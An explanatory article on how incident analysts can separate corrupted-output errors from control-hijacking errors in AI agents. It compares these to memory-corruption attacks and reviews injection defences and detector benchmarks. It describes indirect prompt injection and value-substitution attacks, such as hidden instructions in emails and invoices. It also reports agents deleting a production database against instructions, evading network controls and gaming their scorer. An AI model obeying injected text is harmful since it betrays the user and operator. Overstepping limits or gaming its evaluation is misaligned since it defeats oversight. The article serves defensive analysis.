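# Telling corrupted-output errors from control-hijacking errors when analysing AI agent incidents

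## The two kinds of error and why analysts might separate them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. Companies use agents to answer email, write software, search the web and handle payments. When an agent causes harm, someone has to work out what happened, repair the damage and decide who should be told. Existing records give them little detail to work from. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) compared the main public databases of AI incidents and found that none consistently required the facts needed to analyse agent incidents, such as what role the agent played, which tools it had and how the problem entered the system.

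An agent can do harm because it says something wrong and someone relies on it (a corrupted-output error), or because data it reads takes over what it does (a control-hijacking error). Whether incident analysts should separate the two depends on some facts about how agents work.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program puts the user's request in a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

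Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, and that other code executes the request and returns the result. The model therefore never accesses a file or a bank account directly, and an agent can do only what its connected tools allow. Within those limits, the model's text determines what happens.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, put the loop in formal terms. At round *k* the model picks an action on the basis of the context *c*ₖ₋₁, which holds the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and everything that has happened so far. The action is either "stop" or call(*t*, *x*), meaning tool *t* with arguments *x*. Running the call produces an observation, and the context grows:

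*c*ₖ = *c*ₖ₋₁ ⊕ *τ*ₖ

Here *τ*ₖ is the trace of the model's reasoning, calls and observations, and ⊕ means appending the new turn. A conventional agent removes nothing from this trace, so a sentence from a web page in round one is still in the context when the model chooses its action in round four.

### Instructions and data in one channel

The context thus mixes text from the operator and the user with untrusted data, which is anything the agent reads that neither of them wrote or vouched for, such as a web page, an email or a tool's reply. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from the US standards agency NIST, notes that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. In Anthropic's interface, for example, when a developer's own code runs a tool, the result returns to the model, labelled as a tool result,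 inside a message with the user's role.

Developers intend such labels to determine whose instructions have authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. It gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. This is a training goal that OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully meet.

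*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine can keep commands separate from stored values, but a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it. Any separation between instructions and data therefore has to be added on top of the model.

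In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally separate text by its role label. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to infer the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then gave it text that sounded like a user but was labelled as a tool's output. The classifier mostly reported a user, though it should have reported a tool if labels determined how the model represented the text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

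### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in data that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. An indirect attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system, only a place to leave text that the system will later retrieve. The paper demonstrated the technique on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where instructions on a web page could steer the assistant while hidden from the person viewing the page. It compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

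An injection that arrives early in a task has more chances to succeed, because it stays in the context and the model processes it again at every later decision. Wen and colleagues measured attacks on an undefended agent in AgentDojo, a test suite that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking work. In four-round tasks, injected instructions succeeded about 61 percent of the time when they arrived in the first round, 15 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third.

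Few specialists expect a complete fix for prompt injection. David C thinks there may never be one, and Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Indirect prompt injection is a technique rather than a type of harm, and it can produce either a false summary or an email that nobody wanted sent.

### Two invoice cases

Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant access to its mailbox, where it can read and send email. Each week, a user asks the assistant to list the invoices that have come in and the amount due on each. The user then pays the invoices from that list.

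Suppose the assistant lists a supplier's €1,480 invoice as €14,800, and the user trusts the list and pays ten times the amount owed. This is a **corrupted-output error**, which means harm that occurs because a person or another system relies on wrong content from the agent, whatever made it wrong. "Content" includes more than messages to a user. Bolin points out that a coding agent's primary output is often the code it writes, and faulty code can do damage when another system runs it.

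Another week, an email contains an instruction for any assistant that processes it to forward every invoice in the mailbox to an outside address. The assistant reads the email while preparing the list, calls its send function and forwards the invoices. The list itself may still be completely correct. This is a **control-hijacking error**, meaning harm that arises because ingested data made the agent take an action that its user and operator had not asked for.

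The wrong total did no damage until the user acted on it, but the forwarding did damage without anyone relying on the output, because the invoices had been sent before anyone read the list.

### Reasons to separate them

The most obvious reason to separate the two kinds of error is that they need different repairs. Checking each listed total against the invoice's line items would have caught the overpayment, and blocking mail to unknown addresses would have stopped the forwarding, but neither would have prevented the other error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into the system's design, the context it worked in and its errors in handling a task, because each points to different corrections by different parties. A misread total fits the category of task-handling errors, while hostile text in an inbox belongs to the context.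 OpenAI also lists being misled by a third party separately from mistakes in execution and gives each its own countermeasures, but it draws the line differently, grouping hidden instructions on a website with simple misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

The two kinds of error may also need different alarms. David C recommends logging an agent's tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and failed calls can reveal the early stages. The log of the week with the wrong total would look normal, because the user wanted every call in it. Only a comparison with the invoice would reveal the mistake.

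Analysts would also estimate the damage from the two errors differently. The misread total cost the firm the overpayment, and an analyst would next ask how many other totals the assistant got wrong. For a hijacked agent, David C sets the upper limit at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. An attacker can also keep trying, whereas nobody is trying to make a misreading recur. When NIST ran five hijacking tasks against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, the average success rate rose from 57 percent on a single attempt to 80 percent over 25 attempts.

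Separating the errors also helps analysts decide who should receive the report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts safety reporting with security reporting. Safety reporting starts from a harmful event, usually one involving a model failure such as biased or invented output, and is meant to protect people from the system. Security reporting is designed for cases where an attacker exploits a flaw and harms the operator, and is meant to protect the system from outsiders. The overpayment suits a safety report, while the forwarded invoices suit a security report.

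### Reasons not to

Both errors may come from misplaced trust in text. The user believed a figure because the assistant had written it down, and the assistant treated a stranger's email as a request. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes this view furthest, arguing that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through plausible stories, more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 posed as a routine follow-up on a company restructuring and mentioned, among other chores, that the assistant was authorized to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing. Filtering out such a message poses the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore prefers to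 limit what a misled agent can do, as a company limits the refunds a support worker can give.

This argument works well for deception but is weaker for the misread total. The supplier sent an honest invoice, and the error came from misreading it. A spending limit might have capped the loss, but better judgment about whom to believe would not have helped.

Mixed cases are harder to dismiss. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that injected text could make a model give wrong summaries of documents or emails. Suppose a hidden line in an invoice makes the assistant overstate the amount due. The user asked for a list and got one, so the agent took no unrequested action, and the resulting overpayment is a corrupted-output error by the definitions above. But an attacker caused it, and the repair and the report would be much like those for the forwarded invoices. Wen and colleagues divide the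 effects of injection into changes to which actions an agent takes and changes to the data it works with, and say the two can overlap. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) give the example of one invoice that contains both a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number. The account number alone can misdirect a payment even when the agent follows exactly the steps its user intended. This is known as value substitution.

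Attackers already send emails of this mixed sort. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices from October 2026 that carried invisible instructions for email agents. A single message could lead a clerk to pay a false bill and an assistant to follow hidden instructions.

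Much harm may fit neither class. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The loss did not depend on anyone believing a wrong answer. It counts as a mistaken action, a harmful action that the agent chose itself with no ingested instruction or planted value behind it, so an analyst with only two classes could not classify it. Of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, 92 are failures without an adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. Some of the 92 may be corrupted-output errors, because the registry codes separately whether the agent acted or a person acted on its output. The registry is also a selection of public disclosures, so it cannot show how common each kind of failure is.

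Software engineers had to make a similar distinction, between corrupted data and seized control, before AI agents existed. For agents, the distinction is useful only if it helps analysts handle incidents. An analyst detects an incident and preserves the record, classifies the incident, tests that classification by replaying what happened, estimates how far the harm can spread, chooses fixes, decides who must be told and when, and finally counts the incident with others of its kind.

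## How software security separates corrupted data from seized control

The older distinction, between corrupted data and seized control, comes from research on memory corruption, in which an attacker uses a bug to overwrite parts of a running program's memory. Some of that memory determines which instruction the processor runs next, and the rest holds ordinary values such as names, settings and account numbers. An attacker can do serious damage by overwriting either kind, but for years most defences protected only the first.

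### Overwriting a return address

When one function (a routine within a program) calls another, the processor saves a return address, which marks where the first function should resume. This address usually sits close to the second function's temporary storage. Suppose the second function copies text from the network into a 200-byte space in that storage without checking the length. An attacker can send a longer text that runs past the end of the space and overwrites the return address. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the address the attacker put there, which may be the start of code that the attacker also sent. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes this as a string of data so long that it turns into commands.

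Researchers call return addresses and similar values **control data** because they determine what the processor runs next. An attacker who overwrites them seizes the program's control flow, meaning which instructions run and in what order. The attacker can then do anything the program has permission to do, and often starts a shell, a program that carries out typed commands.

### Overwriting an ordinary variable

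In the early 2000s most attacks on memory overwrote control data, and many new defences targeted them. Researchers knew that an attacker could leave control data alone and overwrite ordinary values instead, but they generally thought such attacks were rare against real software. In 2005 Chen, Xu and colleagues tested that belief in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, using five servers with known bugs. The usual exploits for these bugs overwrote control data, so the researchers tried to reach the same result through the same bugs without changing it.

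| Server | Value overwritten | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WU-FTPD (file transfer) | Stored ID number of the logged-in user | An ordinary user gains administrator rights |
| Null HTTPD (web) | Folder from which the server may run programs | The server runs a shell |
| NetKit Telnetd (remote login) | Name of the program that checks passwords | The server starts a shell instead |
| GHTTPD (web) | Pointer to a web address that the server has already checked | The server acts on an unchecked address and starts a shell |
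| SSH Communications' server (secure login) | Flag recording whether the user has logged in | The attacker gets in without a password |

The file-transfer attack changed only one number in the server's memory, and the server ran only its own code throughout. The server started with the rights of root, the administrator account, whose ID is 0. It gave up those rights when a user logged in, took them back briefly for each file transfer, and then read the user's ID from memory to drop them again. Chen and colleagues logged in as an ordinary user, Alice, with ID 109, and used the bug to change her stored ID to 0. At the next transfer, the server took back its root rights and then switched to user 0, so it kept them. The researchers could now download the system's password file, edit it to give Alice root rights, and upload it again.

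In the SSH attack, the researchers sent an oversized packet in place of a password. The packet overwrote the login flag, so the server opened a root session even though the password check failed. The researchers switched off the server's checksum validation for this test because their program did not yet compute a correct checksum. Someone else had already published an attack that did compute one, so the shortcut probably does not weaken the result much.

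All five attacks gained the same privileges as the control-data attacks on the same bugs, but they were harder to build. An attacker has to know how the program uses its memory and trigger the bug after the program stores the critical value but before it last uses it. Chen and colleagues failed against Sendmail, a mail server they knew less well. They did not expect such obstacles to last, because anyone who finds a new bug in a web server can reuse the idea of changing its program folder.

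This kind of damage doesn't require an attacker. The same researchers had earlier studied random hardware faults and found that a single flipped bit could make a server accept a user who had failed to prove their identity. The flipped bit is the closest equivalent in this literature to the invoice assistant's misread total, because nobody planted either wrong value.

### Control-flow integrity and what it misses

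Control-flow integrity is a family of defences against hijacking. Cheng, Ahmed and colleagues explain in *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks with Existing and Potential Defense Approaches* that it relies on a graph of every valid path through a program. Before the program jumps to an address it has read from memory, the defence checks whether the graph allows the jump. A return address that points to an attacker's code fails this check.

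The file-transfer attack passes this check because every jump goes where the programmers intended. Other defences of the period also missed it. Some systems block code from running in memory meant for data, but the attack adds no code. Some intrusion detectors learn which sequences of requests a program normally makes to the operating system, but changing the user ID does not alter that sequence. Chen and colleagues thought that a detector trained on the arguments of those requests might notice a web server launching a shell. It would still miss the SSH attack, which did not change any arguments.

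In 2016, *Data-Oriented Programming*, by Hu, Shinde and colleagues, showed that an attacker can run a program of their own by corrupting only ordinary data. Such attacks had seemed limited to changing or leaking a few values. The technique uses operations that a program already performs, such as adding two numbers or copying a value. Suppose a server performs several of these inside a loop that handles incoming messages, and a bug lets each message overwrite the variables involved. The attacker can then choose which values the server adds on each pass, and can keep the loop going by overwriting its counter. A series of messages can therefore act as the attacker's program while the server stays on valid paths through its own code.

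Hu and colleagues proved that this method can be Turing-complete, meaning that it can perform any computation a computer can. They found the necessary operations in eight of the nine real programs they examined, and confirmed that in two of them an attacker could chain the operations into a Turing-complete attack. They also built three complete attacks. One turned a server into a bot that took commands over the network, and another changed memory permissions to defeat a form of control-flow integrity. In these cases the attacker corrupts only data but still decides what the program computes.

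### A useful distinction that left a gap

Separating control hijacking from attacks on ordinary data gave defenders a small set of values to guard first, and guarding them made hijacking much harder. Cheng and colleagues write that many attackers then turned to ordinary data, although the works they cite for this are academic demonstrations. Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, instead describes a shift in researchers' attention. By either account, defences against hijacking had moved well ahead of defences against attacks on ordinary data. According to Chong, attacks on ordinary data can still bypass the main commercially deployed protections, and the defences designed to stop them are too slow, require changes to existing software or hardware, or stop only one or two attack types.

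It was a mistake to treat valid control flow as evidence that a program was safe, and an analyst would repeat it by clearing an agent because its log contained only the expected tool calls. Control flow can still provide clues about corrupted data. Cheng and colleagues found that data-oriented programming tends to leave odd combinations of branches and unusual repetition in a program's control flow. But that finding covers only one elaborate technique, and changing a single user ID may not leave any such trace.

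Each bug in Chen and colleagues' experiments allowed both kinds of attack, so an analyst cannot identify the bug from the class of attack alone. The analyst therefore needs to record what the attacker changed and, separately, the flaw that made the change possible. Preventing programs from writing outside their allotted memory would stop both kinds of attack, but Chong reports an average performance overhead of 116 percent for one such scheme.

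### Injection and the confused deputy

An injection flaw arises when a program builds a command by combining its own text with someone else's. In SQL injection, for instance, a website inserts a visitor's name into a database command, but the "name" contains further commands, which the database runs. Schneier groups SQL injection with buffer overflows and prompt injection because in all three a computer treats data as instructions. Developers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values to the database separately, but they can't separate instructions from data this way with a language model.

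In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C therefore recommends another comparison, the **confused deputy**. This is a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority to do something for them that they lack the authority to do themselves. The stranger who emailed the invoice assistant could not open the firm's mailbox, but the assistant could, and it forwarded the contents.

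Whether an incident involves a confused deputy depends on whose authority the action used and whose purpose it served, so both corrupted data and seized control can qualify. An attacker who plants an account number in an invoice uses the assistant's authority to pay, just as the attacker in the forwarding case used its authority to send mail. The accidentally misread total involves no confused deputy, because the error served no outsider's purpose.

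Deputies can also pass authority to one another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The token leaks to a second agent with fewer privileges during a handover. An attacker who sends that agent a suitable request can then make a private code repository public or delete it.

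In conventional software, a program can check who made a request and use only that person's permissions. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the NCSC warns that the traditional fixes do not work for language models. One difficulty is that an agent's action may depend on text from several people, so there is no single requester whose permissions could apply.

### Two entries in the weakness catalogue

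The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a community-developed catalogue of software and hardware flaws, hosted by the US nonprofit MITRE. Vulnerability reports use its numbers to identify the underlying flaw. Two entries directly concern language models. *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's directions. *CWE-1426* covers products that fail to check a model's output against their security, content or privacy policy.

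Either flaw can lead to corrupted output or control hijacking, even though CWE-1427 concerns text going into the model and CWE-1426 concerns text coming out. MITRE describes consequences of CWE-1427 that range from racial slurs in a reply to an attacker running code, depending on what the developer has connected to the model. Its entry for CWE-1426 warns that unchecked output can trigger other agents unpredictably, with effects such as writing files.

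MITRE allows analysts to use CWE-1427 to classify real vulnerabilities but discourages that use of CWE-1426, because the entry may change substantially and people often misinterpret it. In the April 2025 version of the CWE-1426 page, MITRE directs analysts to CWE-77 (command injection) for most prompt injection, CWE-94 (code injection) when other software executes the model's output as code, and CWE-116 when a product should have encoded the output and did not. CWE-77 is the broader category that contains CWE-1427.

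This advice follows from how MITRE regards prompt injection, as an attack that works against many different weaknesses. It compares many real cases to second-order SQL injection, in which an attacker's text passes through one component before it does damage in another. In these cases the model passes the dangerous input to a component that has a familiar kind of flaw, and repairing the prompt alone would leave that flaw in place.

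Even CWE-1427 may not fit the forwarded invoices, because MITRE cautions that indirect prompt injection can have a different root cause, such as building prompts from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. The misread total is even harder to classify. It breaks no obvious security, content or privacy policy, and the closest entry is the one MITRE discourages using. The catalogue can help an analyst name the flaw an attacker exploited, but MITRE did not design it to classify incidents by the harm that followed.

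### Where the agent taxonomies draw their lines

Newer taxonomies start from how agents fail. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published in December 2025 by a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, matches most of its risks to a named incident. Agent Goal Hijack covers hidden prompts that turn an assistant into a means of stealing data, which is control hijacking. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers convincing explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. Sotiropoulos's example of this is a corrupted-output error caused by an attacker, in which a poisoned entry in an assistant's memory leads it to report that a supplier payment has met policy requirements, and a finance worker approves the fraudulent payment.

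Two other OWASP categories include incidents both with and without an attacker, which an analyst would want to separate. Under Cascading Failures, Sotiropoulos describes a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, after which other agents shut down parts of the network. The category applies whether the false alarm was a hallucination or something an attacker injected. Rogue Agents includes the deletion of the Replit database, which involved no attacker, but Sotiropoulos also lists repeated injections among the causes of rogue behaviour.

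OWASP's separate list for language-model applications comes closer to isolating corrupted output. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and keeps misinformation and improper output handling as separate categories. In Sotiropoulos's summary of the 2025 edition, misinformation is false but credible output that misleads users, and improper output handling is failing to check output before another system uses it. Together, these two categories cover much of what happens when a person or system relies on bad content.

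Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, draws on a year of attacks by the company's own specialists on deployed agents to find weaknesses. It adds seven categories, all concerning adversaries or openings for them. One is goal hijacking, now separate from agent compromise, in which instructions that seem to fit the task quietly redirect the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent. Another is inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions to a coordinating agent that does not check. Microsoft likens this to the confused deputy problem, with the confusion caused by natural language instead of system calls.

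Session context contamination is the new category closest to the boundary between corrupted data and seized control, because it begins as corrupted data and may end in an unwanted action. An adversary introduces data early in a session, and the data biases the agent's later reasoning without triggering a safety control at any step. Microsoft's testers found this highly effective and hard to detect, because neither the data nor any single later step looks clearly abnormal.

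The first version of Cisco's taxonomy treated prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules) as separate attacker objectives. *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which Cisco published later in 2026, merges them under Goal Hijacking. Cisco found the distinction hard to apply, and expects that five researchers classifying the hardest attacks would give different answers. Many techniques serve both purposes, and forcing detection software to choose between overlapping categories had made labels worse and detection less reliable. Cisco still records the source of the input and the relevant defences at a lower level of the taxonomy.

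Cisco added a distinction between attacks and what it calls Agentic Autonomy Failures, in which an agent departs from its task without any identifiable outside instruction. The agent may exceed its authority, drift to a different goal, or pursue the appearance of success, for instance by gaming the test of its work. Cisco classifies the Replit deletion as a case of exceeding authority. It also counts as an autonomy failure an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which agents running with reduced safeguards got around network controls and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reviewers found that many of the agents had recognized the activity as out of scope but kept looking for ways to influence the program scoring them.

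If a user, an attacker, a tool's reply or a poisoned document supplies the new direction, Cisco classifies the case as Goal Hijacking instead. It keeps this distinction because attribution and defence both depend on it. The categories do not cover value substitution, such as a false account number that comes from outside but gives the agent no new goal. Cisco's Goal Hijacking is also broader than control hijacking because it includes directions from users, while control hijacking requires ingested data.

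OWASP, Microsoft and Cisco each use a version of the term "goal hijacking" with a different scope. An analyst who combined their records by label would mix jailbreaks with injected emails and separate some cases that belong together. Cisco's merger suggests a more careful approach, which is to make categories only as fine as people can apply consistently and to keep the underlying facts on record.

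### How far the analogy holds

Some agent errors closely resemble attacks on memory. In the file-transfer attack, the server made the call its programmers intended, but with an altered user ID. In value substitution, an agent makes the intended payment call, but with a false account number. A defence that checks only which tools an agent calls would miss the false account number for the same reason that control-flow integrity misses the altered user ID.

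The analogy is weaker here because an agent's context has no specific place where control resides. A program keeps control data in identifiable places in memory, so engineers can build a defence around it. Chen and colleagues describe one design, Minos, that attaches a bit to every word of memory to record whether its contents came from a trusted source. Minos detects an attack when control data is marked as untrusted. In an agent's context, any text the model reads may affect its next action, even if the text contains no command. For example, a note that a supplier has changed banks might lead an agent to update a payment, warn the user or do nothing.

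An agent also lacks a fixed graph of valid paths. Its model chooses the path during the task, so an analyst has to compare the agent's actions with what the user and operator asked for. This comparison is easy if the user wanted a list of invoices and the agent sent them to a stranger. But if the user had told the agent to "deal with" the inbox, forwarding an invoice to an outside accountant could be helpful or the result of an injection, and the tool call would look the same in both cases.

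Conventional programs do not separate control from data perfectly. The SSH server's login flag was ordinary data, because the processor never jumped to it, but its value determined whether the server opened a session. Much of the text in an agent's context is likewise data that can determine what the agent does, so Wen and colleagues sort injections by their outcome.

Tracking where data came from is one way to recover part of the missing boundary. In conventional software, TaintCheck, a tool that Chen and colleagues discuss, followed untrusted data through a program and could flag its use in requests to the operating system. It raised false alarms when programs had legitimate reasons to use such data there, and it slowed programs by a factor of 5 to 37. Data-flow tracking for agents faces a similar problem with false alarms, since an assistant that pays invoices has to take account numbers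 from documents that strangers send.

Attackers of agents also have different incentives from attackers of conventional software. Chen and colleagues thought software attackers had concentrated on control data because hijacking was easier and required little knowledge of the particular program. But planting a false account number in an invoice requires no knowledge of an agent's internals, so defenders of agents have less reason to expect attackers to try hijacking first and corrupt data only once hijacking becomes difficult.

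## Detecting each kind of error and preserving the record

An attacker may find it as easy to plant a false value as to take over an agent's actions, and an agent can also misread a document that no one has tampered with. A firm that runs agents has to watch for all of these failures, which leave different traces.

### What each error leaves behind

A hijacked agent can leave three signs in its log: a tool reply containing text that reads like an instruction, an action that does not follow from the user's task, and data sent to a new destination. The log from the week the assistant forwarded the invoices would contain an email with orders for any assistant that read it, a send call when the user had asked only for a list, and an unfamiliar recipient address.

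No single sign proves a hijack. Harmless emails from colleagues often contain instructions, and a real new supplier will have an unfamiliar address. An injection also may not be worded as a command. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message about a company's procedure for new staff, which mentions that someone must collect the messages from every workplace chat channel and send them to an outside website for an audit. This text got past PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to remove injected instructions.

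People who view a page that an agent read may not see the injection in it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, reviewed the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages. Across these pages and two smaller sources, about 70 percent of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as HTML comments and metadata. An analyst who saves only a screenshot would lose this evidence, so the record has to include the raw reply that the agent received.

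A corrupted output, such as the misread total, leaves an ordinary trace, so someone can detect it only by comparing it with the truth outside the system. If the log holds a copy of the supplier's invoice, the comparison is quick, but nothing in the log would prompt anyone to make it. If the copy is itself wrong, perhaps because a scan lost a decimal point, only the supplier or the firm's own order records can show the correct total. The firm may well first learn of the error when an overpaid supplier phones.

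When a value has been substituted, the only visible sign may be an account number that differs from the one on file. A mistaken action appears as something nobody requested, with no suspicious text before it. After Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, an analyst who searched only for injected instructions would have found none.

### How AttriGuard attributes a tool call

Judging whether an action follows from the user's task is difficult to automate. AttriGuard, the system that He and colleagues built, does it by checking whether the agent would still propose the action if the data it had read lost most of its power to steer. The researchers first define an ideal measure, the control effect of the data on a tool call *c* at step *t*:

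CE*ₜ*(*c*) = log *pₜ*(*c*) − log *pₜ*⁽⁰⁾(*c*)

Here *pₜ*(*c*) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the data as it arrived, and *pₜ*⁽⁰⁾(*c*) is the same probability when the data still supplies facts but can no longer direct the agent. A result near zero suggests the user's request accounts for the call, and a large one suggests the data does. Commercial models do not generally reveal these probabilities, and no one can perfectly remove a text's ability to direct the agent, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison in five steps.

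1. The agent reads the data in full and proposes a tool call. AttriGuard holds the call before it runs.
2. A second language model rewrites the untrusted data. It turns structured text that resembles a tool call into plain sentences, and it turns commands into descriptions, so that an order to send a document becomes a remark that the text calls for sending it. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons that make an action seem necessary.
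3. AttriGuard gives the agent's model a copy of the session with the same user request and the same past actions, but with the rewritten data. The model then proposes its next calls again.
4. AttriGuard compares the two proposals. The original call fails if the second proposal does not use the same tool, and passes if it uses the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.
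5. A call that passes runs normally. If a call fails, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to keep to the user's task.

In the forwarding case, the second proposal would probably continue with the list of invoices and contain no send call. AttriGuard would then attribute the send call to the email and block the call. If the past actions were not copied into the second run, the two runs would diverge for harmless reasons, and AttriGuard would wrongly flag some of those differences as hijacks.

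An agent could also skip the comparison and work from the rewritten text alone, but it would lose details it needs. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 62 percent of ordinary tasks this way, against 71 percent with the comparison. The rewriting also has to be fairly thorough. When the researchers only flattened structured text and left commands as they were, 12 percent of attacks succeeded.

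When He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo, the test suite that Wen and colleagues also used, none of the four standard attack wordings succeeded against any model. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out about a third of the injected tasks under the two most effective wordings.

Extra model calls at each step raised the average time per task from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama 3.3 70B. Token use roughly doubled on Llama. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 58 to 67 percent on Gemini and fell from 60 to 54 percent on Llama. CaMeL, a design that plans an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted data, also stopped every attack, but on Gemini it took 165 seconds per task and completed only 38 percent of ordinary tasks.

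Long tasks cause more false alarms because every legitimate call must pass the comparison. On travel tasks, which can need up to 18 calls, Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20 percent. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm a suspect call in such cases instead of blocking it.

The perfect score covers only some of the attacks an incident analyst needs to detect. He and colleagues removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases because AttriGuard does not try to stop two kinds of attack. One kind achieves its aim through text alone, such as a biased review. In the other, the user has let untrusted data determine what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete whatever is on a to-do list that strangers can edit.

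AttriGuard therefore would not detect the misread total, or a hidden line that made the assistant overstate an amount due. It might also miss a false account number. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice into the account printed on it, the rewritten invoice still contains that account, and the agent would propose the same payment in both runs. A similar problem arises when an attacker's goal could pass for part of the task. If a web page merely mentions that another site has more information, an agent may visit that site, and the user's request might justify the visit.

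### Injection detectors

Many firms use something cheaper, a small classifier that scans each tool reply for injected instructions before the agent reads it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these detectors on the replies that agents actually receive. To get replies guaranteed to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, without a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled every reply that had changed as injected.

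The table gives results for six of the detectors. False alarms are the share of harmless replies that a detector flagged at its normal setting. Liu measured the detection rates after adjusting each detector to flag 1 percent of the harmless texts in that test. BIPIA is an older collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
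|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A firm that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught almost none of the AgentDojo injections. PIGuard also gave its highest danger score to a reply that said only that a password had been updated. Since a task can involve several replies, PIGuard's false alarms would have interrupted 60 percent of AgentDojo's tasks.

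The likely explanation is the form of the training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 texts from BIPIA, including the surrounding emails and tables. They also trained it on most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short separate prompts, and PIGuard detected those attacks no better than ones it had never seen. Liu found no examples from any of the three tests in the Horizon-Labs detector's training data, but that data looked like tool replies.

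*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness when the subject of the text changed. One small detector recognized only 44 percent of attacks phrased in the language of programming. It recognized nearly all attacks in legal text but also blocked more of the legitimate queries there.

Liu also asked two general-purpose language models to judge whether a reply was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. One, Qwen2.5-7B, caught more than 60 percent of BIPIA's attacks on code but only 1 percent of the injections meant to change how the assistant answered the user's own question. The prompt asked about actions, and Liu did not try other wordings, so a broader prompt might have caught more. Still, a detector designed to catch hijacked actions can miss injected text that only corrupts an answer.

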